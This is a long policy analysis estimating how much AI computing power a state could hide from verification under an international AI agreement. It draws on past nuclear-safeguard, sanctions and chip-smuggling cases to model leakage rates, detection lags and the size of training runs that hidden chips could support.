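Five well-known cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016) covers 253 sensitive plants that states built between 1939 and 2012, mostly to enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used fuel. It records when construction and operation began, and flags plants that a state may have built in secret. Al Kibar is not in the dataset because it was a reactor. The other cases in the table make up at most a few per cent of the dataset's plants.

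A count of the secret plants in the dataset would still be a poor guide to how often states cheat. The United States broke no agreement when it hid its first enrichment plants in Tennessee during the Second World War, and neither did the Soviet Union when it hid its own soon afterwards. The dataset can also include only what has since become known, so it omits any plant that stayed secret.

As with the chip diversions, the known lags probably understate how long secret plants stay hidden. Suppose half of all secret plants are discovered after four years and the other half after 30, for an average of 17 years. Someone who studied only plants begun in the past 20 years would know about only those discovered after four years, and would report an average of four.

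Lists of hidden sites can also leave out cases with very short lags, which creates a bias in the other direction. If a spy reports a plan for a secret plant and a quiet diplomatic protest ends it, nobody adds the case to the list. It is hard to know which bias is bigger, but the missing long lags matter more to a state deciding whether to trust an agreement.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few complete weapons programmes have stayed secret. First, a state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has one. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. Second, new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. Both arguments are reasonable for whole programmes but weaker for an extra plant in an existing programme. Independent analysts did not publicly identify a suspected second North Korean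 enrichment plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang, until 2018, when it may already have been running for more than a decade.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The discoveries in Iraq embarrassed the IAEA and the governments behind it. In 1993 the IAEA started a programme to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The programme led to the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, a template for an agreement that a state can sign in addition to its standard safeguards agreement.

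A state with an Additional Protocol has to report much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and ordinary buildings on nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. The longer list also makes lying riskier, because a state has few innocent reasons to leave a centrifuge workshop off its declaration. If an inspector finds an undeclared workshop, even an empty one, that suggests the state is hiding something.

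Inspectors can also ask to visit almost any other location in the country. There they first take environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces with a cloth to pick up uranium particles, and may use other methods if the samples don't settle the question. Uranium is hard to clean up completely. In 2003 inspectors found traces of enriched uranium in a Tehran workshop even though Iran had kept them out for months and renovated it. But the protocol has a loophole, because a state may reply that it can't provide access as long as it makes "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the inspectors at a neighbouring location or in some other way.

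The protocol didn't give the IAEA a way to search a whole country. Baker concludes that the agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services to learn where to look, and that it has no comprehensive process of its own for finding secret sites. It can then do something the services can't, which is to investigate on the spot and reach a finding that other countries believe. (The Panel of Experts on North Korea did a similar job until Russia ended its mandate.)

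Even cooperative states wait a long time for the IAEA to clear them of undeclared nuclear activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. The protocol is voluntary, and although more than half of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members without nuclear weapons have adopted it, many have not.

### A good record with few tests

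Baker's review covers three kinds of nuclear agreement and finds that, in each, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. For treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, that system is the standard IAEA agreement combined with an Additional Protocol. For treaties that limit American and Soviet or Russian missiles, it is the inspections under the intermediate-range missile treaty and two later treaties on long-range weapons. For bans on nuclear tests, it is a network of 300 sensor stations that monitors for nuclear explosions and detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

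Weaker verification systems failed repeatedly. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities when only the standard IAEA agreement applied to them, and the agency didn't notice. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. There were a couple of exceptions, including North Korea, where the IAEA's first inspections in the early 1990s found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

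The contrast is good evidence that wider access helps, but the stronger systems' clean record comes from very few attempts to evade them, as Baker acknowledges. Suppose inspectors had faced three attempts and caught them all. A system that missed 63% of attempts would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty, so we couldn't rule out a system that bad with 95% confidence. The count would also omit any attempt that succeeded, since nobody would know about it.

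Some successful detections came years after the violation. In 2014 the United States alleged that Russia had tested a banned missile, the only serious allegation of secret cheating under the three missile treaties. Press reports dated the first tests to as early as 2008. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying an Additional Protocol. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites there and found man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. The IAEA later concluded that the sites had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, so inspectors found the evidence more than 15 years after the work.

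Satellite images show work at Fordow between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The apparent pause roughly matches the period from December 2003 to February 2006, when Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider powers. The risk of an inspection may have deterred Iran. But Fordow began as part of a weapons plan that formally ended in 2003, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* maintains that the project continued in secret after that. If so, inspectors missed it despite their wider powers.

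### The uranium that inspectors lost track of

When Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. The IAEA had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60% enrichment, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235. That is more than ten "significant quantities", the IAEA's unit for the approximate amount of material from which a nuclear bomb could be made. In the chemical form Iran kept it in, the whole stock would take up about 130 litres, excluding containers.

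The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran agreed to new inspection procedures in September 2025, then declared the agreement void in November after the IAEA's board passed a resolution against Iran. In February 2026 the agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked to check the uranium. Iran refused, citing the continuing threat of attack. At the end of the month the United States and Israel began bombing again.

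In June 2026 the IAEA still could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, in what form, or where it was. The only Iranian nuclear site it had been able to inspect that spring was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that this was still the case in November. The agency aims to detect the loss of such material within one month, but by early December nobody had checked Iran's for almost 18 months.

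Inspectors may not be able to restore their records of Iran's centrifuges even if they return. They lost access to the workshops that make them in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, so they don't know how many it has made since. Without a reliable starting figure, they could count the centrifuges Iran presented but couldn't tell whether it had held others back.

Iran has declared one of its enrichment plants, but inspectors don't know where it is. Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* concludes that Iran intended the plant for the Isfahan tunnels. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)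 reports that diplomats believe the same, but the IAEA wrote in November that it didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council simply because it cannot verify compliance, as Baker explains, although in practice it tends to wait for clearer evidence. Its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the attack, because Iran had cooperated poorly for years over undeclared sites.

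### The tunnels near Natanz

Outsiders know where Pickaxe Mountain is, about a mile south of the Natanz enrichment plant, but not what Iran intends to do inside it. Satellite images have shown its construction for six years. Iran has described the site since 2021 as a centrifuge factory, while Western intelligence agencies suspect that it will also hold an undeclared enrichment plant, according to FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026). The halls may be up to 100 metres underground, deeper than Fordow and possibly out of reach of the largest American conventional bombs.

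*Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, September 2025) reported late-stage construction but no acceleration. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction in 2026 than at any earlier point in the site's history. Bermudez's most recent imagery was from 9 August, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026). In late November President Trump said the United States had not seen "any real activity" there recently. Both accounts may be right, since work could have slowed in the autumn.

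More satellite images of the tunnel entrances are unlikely to show what the tunnels are for. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2025 that satellite imagery was not enough and called for IAEA inspectors on the ground, according to CSIS. Iran has nevertheless kept the inspectors out.

*Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) describes another site, a group of tunnels near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Building work became visible in December 2025. When the Institute for Science and International Security publicised the site about eleven months later, it had at least four active tunnel entrances. The institute says it can't rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told Cook that the layout resembles Iran's missile bases, but that it was too early to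 know.

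## What the cases share, and what carries over to an agreement

The table below compares the evasion cases and also includes the missile that the United States accused Russia of testing in breach of the 1987 treaty. Baker, drawing on a statement by the US Director of National Intelligence, estimates that the accusation came about five years after the missile's development began.

| Controlled good | Leakage, with its denominator | Detection lag | Response lag | What revealed it | Who evaded |
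|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips bound for China | 3% of the world's stock; a third of China's | 2 to 3 years in the two largest schemes | Days at most after charges; 15 to 17 months after the first warning | Company audits, private messages, a stock count, journalists | Private firms and brokers |
| AI dies made for Huawei | Over 2 million dies; share unknown | 10 to 21 months | Weeks | A private firm that took a chip apart | Huawei, apparently through another firm's order |
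| Machine tools for the Soviet navy | Eight machines; share unknown | About 4 years | Deliveries had already ended | A dismissed employee | A Soviet state buyer and two exporters |
| Battlefield goods for Russia | 84 to 90% of pre-war trade in 2023; under 50% in later, patchier records | Under 1 year | Months on some routes; many still open | Trade statistics | Traders supplying a state under sanctions |
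| Iranian crude oil | 53 to 74% of earlier exports, in 2024 | Days to weeks | Years | Ship tracking, satellite images | Iran and Chinese refiners |
| Russian oil | Two-thirds of seaborne exports on the shadow fleet (often lawful) | Weeks | Years | Ship tracking, satellite images | Russia and tanker owners |
| Fuel for North Korea | Perhaps 30 to 44% of earlier purchases, in 2023 | 1 to 6 months | None in almost 6 years | Satellite images of tankers | North Korea and its suppliers |
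| Centrifuge parts | Unknown | Up to 3 years to first intelligence | Months for Pakistan; 14 years for Iran | Intelligence services | Khan's network, for four states |
| Secret nuclear plants | Unknown | 1 to 6 years from the start of construction | 6 months for Syria; never for North Korea | A defector, exiles, foreign intelligence | States, most of them treaty members |
| A banned Russian missile | Fewer than 100 deployed five years after the accusation | About 5 years | None; the United States left the treaty | American intelligence | A treaty member |

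The figures for battlefield goods, Iranian crude and North Korean fuel all measure the share of trade that survived the restrictions, so we can reasonably compare them, with some care about the baselines. The chip figures are shares of a stock, so an average of the whole column would be meaningless. Nobody has estimated how many banned chips Chinese firms would have bought without the controls, so we can't tell whether the share of trade that survived is larger or smaller for chips than for oil.

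### Cheap goods and willing outsiders

Russia's electronics imports fit the expectation that cheap goods with many sellers get past sanctions most often, because no agency can watch thousands of small deals. Its machine tool imports do not. Machine tools are expensive and come from far fewer makers, yet Russia imports more of them than it did before the ban. Iranian crude is also a poor fit, since the tankers are easy to watch and at least half of the trade had survived by 2024.

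In each of these trades, a large economy also stayed outside the ban. China sold Russia electronics and machine tools, and bought Iran's oil. Where the manufacturers answered to cooperating governments, a single intervention could achieve a lot, as when France held back 9,000 of the 10,000 bellows Pakistan had ordered.

China, the most important country outside the sanctions coalition, would be a party to an agreement with the United States. For that reason alone, it would be a mistake to apply the 84 to 90% figure for battlefield goods to computing power.

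### What gave violators away

Insiders, private messages and intelligence sources exposed many of these violations, and routine checks exposed few. Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it started mainly because national intelligence services had told it where to look. In Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. The agency's ordinary procedures did not prompt the investigation in any of the four. (Even the exile group's famous announcement about Natanz may have come second. Baker finds it persuasive that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA.)

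Checks by sellers have a similar record. One broker's order for servers with 2,400 H100s was large enough to trigger a mandatory Nvidia inspection, but Epoch AI still lists it among the diversions that apparently succeeded.

Oil, fuel and the Russian electronics don't fit the pattern. Analysts find hidden oil and fuel cargoes by routinely watching ports and ship signals, and economists traced the electronics through customs statistics. In all of these cases the goods had to keep moving through places that outsiders could observe. Routine checks also worked in a few cases where inspectors had a list to compare with what they found. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed came up 50,000 chips short, and the IAEA's first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had understated its plutonium.

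A chip in an undeclared building is on no list and doesn't have to move, so the relevant detection lags are those for closed sites, which are measured in years. The trackers' success with tankers gives little reason to expect chips to be found faster.

### When the response is slow

The response to the trade in Iranian oil and North Korean fuel, which China and Russia shielded, took far longer than detection or never came. But a powerful protector is neither necessary nor sufficient for a slow response. No government publicly defended the alleged Supermicro scheme, yet 15 months passed between the first known warning and the arrests because investigators needed evidence that would stand up in court. The United States left Khan's sales to Iran alone for 14 years partly because it needed Pakistan.

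After the United States threatened Indian banks, India's electronics exports to Russia fell by about 95% in a month, even though India had not joined the sanctions on Russia. Israel bombed Syria's reactor six months after identifying it, without seeking any permission that would have been hard to get.

The quick responses were all aimed at a manufacturer, a bank or a weak state, which the responder could hurt without unacceptable harm to itself. In a compute agreement, the accused could be a nuclear power with the world's largest or second-largest economy. The missile case is probably the best guide to that situation. The United States accused Russia, Russia kept the missile, and the treaty collapsed. Baker thinks the United States still caught the violation before it gave Russia a substantial advantage, since five years later Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than a fifteenth as many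 missiles as the Soviet Union had before the treaty. A hidden cluster of chips could benefit a violator much sooner.

### Why an agreement might leak less

Iran and Russia never agreed to the sanctions on their oil, so they have no duty to declare a cargo or admit an inspector. A treaty party has accepted both duties in advance. Rivals have agreed to a good deal of monitoring before. Uppsala University (2026) counts ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Rivals that accept satellites may still refuse cameras, however. International inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly.

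A treaty party that cheats also has to keep it secret. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification, calls such a party a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for one that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Russia can put its own flag on a tanker that everyone knows is carrying sanctioned oil, but a state that wants to stay inside an agreement cannot be so open and would have to give up many of the easiest methods of evasion.

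Vendors openly advertised the banned chips, and several Chinese start-ups told reporters that they were easy to buy. CNAS describes smugglers relabelling shipments as tea or toys. It estimates that three reported deals earned the smugglers about $140 million, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. So smugglers had to evade only a small foreign agency that had no help from police at the destination. If the Chinese government wanted to comply with an agreement, it could shut down the vendors itself.

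This argument is strong for private smuggling but weaker for a government that has decided to cheat. According to Baker's sources, seven states pursued nuclear weapons while members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a signature and regular inspections have not always been enough to prevent cheating.

The concentration of chip production is a better reason for optimism. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect tracking to work at present because few companies make the chips, or the memory and machines that chip production depends on. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. If it worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could be diverted afterwards. Uranium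 mines and nuclear plants are much more dispersed, as Baker points out, so nuclear inspectors never had this advantage.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically feasible and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. TSMC recorded the Huawei dies under the wrong customer, which suggests that a tracking system has to follow each chip to the building where it will run.

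### Why an agreement might leak more

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the violator is a well-resourced state. Few of the people in the chip cases had such resources. Liaw allegedly put the plan to beat the May deadline in a text message, and Chinese vendors described their sales to American reporters. An intelligence service would avoid both mistakes. It could also keep its procurement out of the customs data and frighten off journalists. Most of the evidence behind the smuggling estimates would then disappear, even if the smuggling continued.

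Chips are also easy to hide in small numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how conspicuous a site would be at different sizes:

- A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on so small a building. One experimental classifier for satellite images found every data centre in its sample above this power level.
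- At 1,000 H100e the site can use air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals and supermarkets. The same classifier missed all four of the data centres in its sample that were below 10 megawatts.
- At 100 H100e everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

These sizes apply to undisguised sites. If a state tried to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they think hiding one of the larger size would be difficult. Their threshold rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But inspectors would lack one of their best nuclear tools, because chips leave nothing like the uranium particles that revealed Iran's workshop. Baker and colleagues add that an underwater data centre would be hard to find through inspections or satellite images.

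Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips for these reasons, and because they expect better distributed training methods to let many small sites work as one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, however, argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and that someone involved would reveal it. The number of sites depends on their size. A network of 100,000 H100e would need 6,250 sites if each held 16, but only 100 if each held 1,000. The larger sites may be just as hard to recognise from above, and a state that can staff a missile force can probably find reliable technicians for 100 buildings.

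A rival that makes its own chips could also leave some of them out of its reports. For now, China could hide only a limited amount of computing power this way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, generously, that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress estimates that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China would.

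Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. It would be easier to under-report the output of a known factory, for example by overstating how many chips failed testing. If a quarter of Huawei's 2026 output were hidden this way, the hidden amount would equal about 1% of Nvidia's output.

The most serious problem is the stock of chips that a state could hide before the agreement begins. Public records do not yet support MIRI's argument that the parties would locate most existing chips at the start, leaving little to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. (These figures are probably in H100e, since the total is close to Epoch AI's own figure in that unit.) They think further work could trace much of the remainder, but that perhaps a million chips,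 or 5% of the total, would still be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, although it was looking just for the largest buildings.

The reasons for optimism therefore apply mostly to future chips, and the reasons for pessimism mostly to existing ones. If an agreement put inspectors in the factories, fewer new chips would probably escape it than past smuggling suggests. For existing chips, past smuggling is a fair guide and could even be an underestimate, since a government can also withhold chips it bought lawfully.

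### Few cases, and only the ones somebody found

The table contains only violations that came to light. This matters little for the oil and electronics figures, which come from estimates of whole trades, but it probably makes the lags look too short, both overall and for the chip schemes and nuclear plants taken separately. There is also some bias the other way, because researchers study the bans that people evade on a large scale, and an order that a cautious seller refuses seldom becomes a case.

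The ten cases are also not fully independent. The Supermicro and Megaspeed schemes may overlap, Natanz and Fordow belonged to the same Iranian programme, and Khan's network supplied two of the states that built secret plants. American intelligence helped find many of the violations, so any blind spot it has would affect several cases at once.

Ten of the violations took place where outsiders could not look: the two large chip schemes, the Huawei dies, the Soviet milling machines, the five nuclear plants and the Russian missile. Their median detection lag is about three years, counting the plants from the start of construction. This excludes Khan's sales, because the known dates are for the first intelligence about them rather than for proof. Counting the two chip schemes as one case and the two Iranian plants as another leaves eight cases. Even if those eight were a random sample, a 93% confidence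 interval for the median would run from the second-shortest lag (about a year and a half) to the second-longest (about five years).

### Low, middle and high values

The values below are judgements informed by the cases. Someone who weighed the same evidence differently could reasonably double or halve the middle ones.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage: the share of the world's AI compute that one party keeps outside monitoring | 0.5% | 3% | 8% |
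| Detection lag | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |

The low leakage value is roughly the share of the end-2025 world total that one hidden site of 100,000 H100e would hold. It assumes that the parties find nearly all existing chips when the agreement starts and that factory tracking works. The middle value is Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China. An agreement would probably reveal some of those chips, but a state could replace them by hiding chips it had bought lawfully or made itself. The high value is the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval, somewhat above the 5% that Koopmanschap and Barten's unaccounted million would represent.

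All three figures are shares of supply, and they apply to chips that exist when the agreement begins. For chips made later under inspection, even 3% is probably too high. The evidence for these figures is almost entirely about China. The United States has far more chips, so 3% of the world's total would be a much smaller part of its stock. That might make the missing chips easier to overlook in its records, but none of the cases tests this.

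A detection lag of one year would roughly match the quickest of the ten closed cases, and would probably require both an early informant and inspectors with wide access. The middle value starts from the three-year median and allows for undiscovered violations. If there are three, each lasting at least four years, the median of all thirteen cases is four years. The high value is based on the longest-running secret programmes in the nuclear cases, Iraq's (nine years) and North Korea's (at least twelve).

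The low value for leakage and the low value for detection lag may not occur together, because a small covert stock is harder to find than a large one. Leakage of 0.5% could easily go undetected for ten years. A state that hid 8% of the world's compute would need so many buildings, and so much power and staff, that it might be caught in one or two years.

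## How much hidden compute the historical rates imply

A short formula turns leakage and detection lag into a number of chips:

covert stock = chips hidden before the deal + (yearly production × share of production leaked × average detection lag)

The first term counts chips that a state already had when the agreement began but did not declare. The second counts new chips that escape monitoring afterwards. Time matters because a leaked chip stays in the covert stock until the other side finds and removes it.

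### A worked example

Suppose the world makes 10 million H100e a year, 1% of them leak to one party, and inspectors find and remove each chip two years after it goes missing. Ignore anything hidden beforehand. The cheat gains 100,000 H100e in the first year and 100,000 in the second. In the third year another 100,000 arrive, but inspectors take away the first year's 100,000. The stock therefore stays at 200,000 for as long as the agreement lasts, which is what the formula gives: 10 million × 1% × 2. (A hospital that admits ten patients a day and keeps each for five days has 50 patients, for the same reason.)

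The steady state depends on inspectors removing the chips they find. The United States and its allies spotted North Korea's fuel tankers within months, but the tankers kept delivering. If that happened with chips, the stock in the example would pass 200,000 and keep rising until old chips failed as fast as new ones arrived. Epoch AI puts the typical life of Nvidia's AI chips at three to six years, so the stock would level off at 300,000 to 600,000. Chip life would then replace the detection lag in the formula, and finding chips sooner would not reduce the stock. If the chips were removed, but only after the parties had argued for a year about the proof, that year should be added to the lag.

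The formula also requires the mean lag across all leaked chips, but past evasion cases are easier to summarise by their median. If inspectors found four equal batches after one, one, two and six years, the median lag would be a year and a half, but the stock would depend on the mean, which is two and a half years. The formula also assumes constant production. When output grows 2.5-fold a year, four years of production total only about 1.6 times the last year's output, so multiplying the latest year's output by four greatly overstates the leaked stock.

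The sum of the two terms is the hidden stock at its largest, just before inspectors find the original cache. If every hidden chip instead had the same chance of discovery each year, the stock would move gradually from the first term towards the second and never reach their sum.

### Putting in 2026 production

AI chip sales for 2026 have to be estimated, and come to about 33 million H100e if recent growth continues. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales by company, shows Nvidia shipping 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total, which implies about 4.5 million for all the companies included. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. At that rate, sales in the four quarters of 2026 would be about 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million H100e.

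One later figure supports this. Google shipped 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and, at the same growth rate, would have shipped 1.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's count of Google's TPU chips shipped by Broadcom that quarter was 2 million.

Epoch AI's 3% is a share of all existing AI compute, not of one year's production, so it doesn't belong in the second term. Using it there with a four-year lag would give 33 million × 3% × 4, or about 4 million H100e, six times the stock that Epoch AI estimated. The same calculation with the high values from the cases, 8% and ten years, would give 26 million, more than all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025.

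Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took 480,000 H100e in 2025. Running the growth rate backwards from the last quarter gives world production of about 13 million H100e that year, so the smuggled share was roughly 3.6%. Inspectors in the chip factories should reduce that share, so 3% is a reasonable high value. The low and middle values below, 0.1% and 0.5%, are judgements. The middle value is 165,000 H100e a year, about a fifth of what Huawei would make in 2026 if it produced 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

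The table shows a hypothetical case in which an agreement began at the start of 2026, when the world had about 20 million H100e, and production then stayed at 33 million H100e a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of existing chips hidden at the start | 0.5% | 3% | 8% |
| Chips hidden at the start | 100,000 | 600,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share of production leaked | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% |
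| Chips leaked each year | 33,000 | 165,000 | 990,000 |
| Years before removal | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Leaked chips in the stock | 33,000 | 660,000 | 5.9 million |
| Covert stock at its largest | 133,000 | 1.26 million | 7.5 million |

The high column uses six years instead of ten because few chips would last longer. (The 660,000 leaked chips in the middle column match Epoch AI's smuggling estimate only by coincidence.)

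The high total is not a credible forecast, though each of the high values behind it may be possible on its own. The total is four times all the compute China had at the end of 2025. It would draw 7.5 gigawatts at one megawatt per thousand H100e, or perhaps half that with newer chips, and no state could plausibly keep that secret for six years.

The middle total is more plausible, but it would still be hard to reach. To hide 600,000 H100e on the first day, China would have to leave about a third of its compute off the declaration. Hiding 3% of the world's stock also becomes harder as that stock grows. By the end of 2026 there would be about 53 million H100e, and 3% of that is 1.6 million, nearly as much as China's entire stock a year earlier. If China had smuggled in no more chips by then, the 660,000 it already had would be only 1.2% of the total. For an agreement that begins in 2027 or later,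 a middle value of 1 or 2% is probably better, unless China's share of the world's chips rises.

### Which input matters most

This table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. The range for production is just from half to double the estimate.

| Input | Range | Covert stock at its largest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of production leaked | 0.1% to 3% | 0.7 to 4.6 million |
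| Share of existing chips hidden | 0.5% to 8% | 0.8 to 2.3 million |
| Yearly production | 16.5 to 66 million | 0.9 to 1.9 million |
| Years before removal | 1 to 6 | 0.8 to 1.6 million |

Over several years, the share of production that leaks has the largest effect on the total number of hidden chips, which is an argument for putting inspectors in the factories. After one year, however, the initial cache matters more. The total would range from 0.3 to 1.8 million depending on how much the state had hidden at the start, and from 0.6 to 1.6 million depending on the production leak. At the middle values, leaked chips take more than three and a half years to outnumber the original cache.

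The lag seems to matter least, but it matters more than the table shows. A short lag also shortens the life of the original cache, and it can determine whether inspectors arrive before a training run finishes.

### What the hidden chips could train

An H100 is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 35% of that for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip does 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China could therefore do about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, if one project could use them all together. At half the chips' rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁷. The table uses the lower, more cautious figure throughout.

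| Covert stock | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of MIRI's limit (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 133,000 H100e (low) | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 360 |
| 660,000 H100e (past smuggling) | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 1,800 |
| 1.26 million H100e (middle) | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 3,400 |
| 7.5 million H100e (high) | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 20,000 |

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 370 H100s could reach in 90 days. Every estimate of hidden compute is much larger than that. If any run above 10²⁴ FLOP counts as a significant violation, historical leakage rates imply that a determined state could commit one.

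The smuggled chips could have trained a model with several times the compute of the largest run as of 2025, but would probably fall a little short of the largest runs of late 2026. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* describes a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as about 500 times larger than any to date, which implies a 2025 record of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) says the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs of late 2026 would use between 2 and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

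A frontier developer needs much more compute than one big run takes, though, because it also runs many experiments and serves customers. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 660,000 is about a sixth of that. A secret project would have no customers to serve, so it could use a larger share of its compute for research and training.

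Using the chips together is the harder condition to meet. The smuggled chips presumably belong to many buyers, and a government would have to collect them or connect their sites. If it managed only one hidden site of 100,000 H100e, a 90-day run would use 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about two-thirds of the 2025 record and 270 times MIRI's limit. Running for a year would make up for much of the difference in size, but it would give inspectors more time.

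### Two forecasts of hidden compute

A member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under the team's proposed agreement, but stresses that nobody knows. Some would be chips hidden before the agreement, and others might be gaming chips bought up and modified, though he thinks this would be easy to detect. He expects the number to shrink as inspectors find some chips and others burn out, but knows of no good estimate of how long burnout takes.

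Even the bottom of this range, 10,000 H100e, would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three days. The proposal therefore can't rely on chip limits alone, and its restrictions on algorithm research may be harder to police. According to a study the MIRI post cites, researchers developed about two-thirds of recent algorithmic advances with less computing power than 16 H100s.

The other forecast comes from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's "Plan A" is a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development without stopping it. The supplement assumes that China starts a competent secret effort to divert compute one year before the deal and that the United States enforces the plan well. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute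 without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

Other accounts of the same work give figures that seem to disagree. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a median of about 0.5%. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author helped write the scenario, says the parties could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

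| Figure | What it refers to | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1.4% | 80% interval in the supplement | 0.1 to 1.4% |
| Roughly 0.5% | The supplement's median | 0.5% |
| 1.5 million H100e | The median in chips, before allowing for detection | 0.5% of 300 million |
| About 500,000 H100e | The amount assumed in one branch of the story | 0.25% of 200 million |
| 98.5% of chips located | Astral Codex Ten's summary | 1.5% |

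The figures are compatible. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029. The medians of 0.5% and 1.5 million chips agree if the total has grown to 300 million by the time the deal begins, which is plausible for a deal made later that year. The 500,000 figure was chosen for one storyline and lies inside the interval. The 98.5% figure is close to the pessimistic end. Astral Codex Ten presents it first as an estimate and later as the minimum share of China's chips that the United States could be sure of. The second description fits the supplement better.

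Whether these forecasts are more optimistic than the historical rates depends on whether hidden compute is measured as a share of the world's total or in chips. The middle historical rate of 3% is well above the AI Futures Project's whole range. But the project's median of 1.5 million hidden chips is slightly above the 1.26 million calculated here, because it applies to a world with about fifteen times as much compute. MIRI's upper guess of 500,000 chips is a third of that median, but it would have been 2.5% of the world's chips at the end of 2025.

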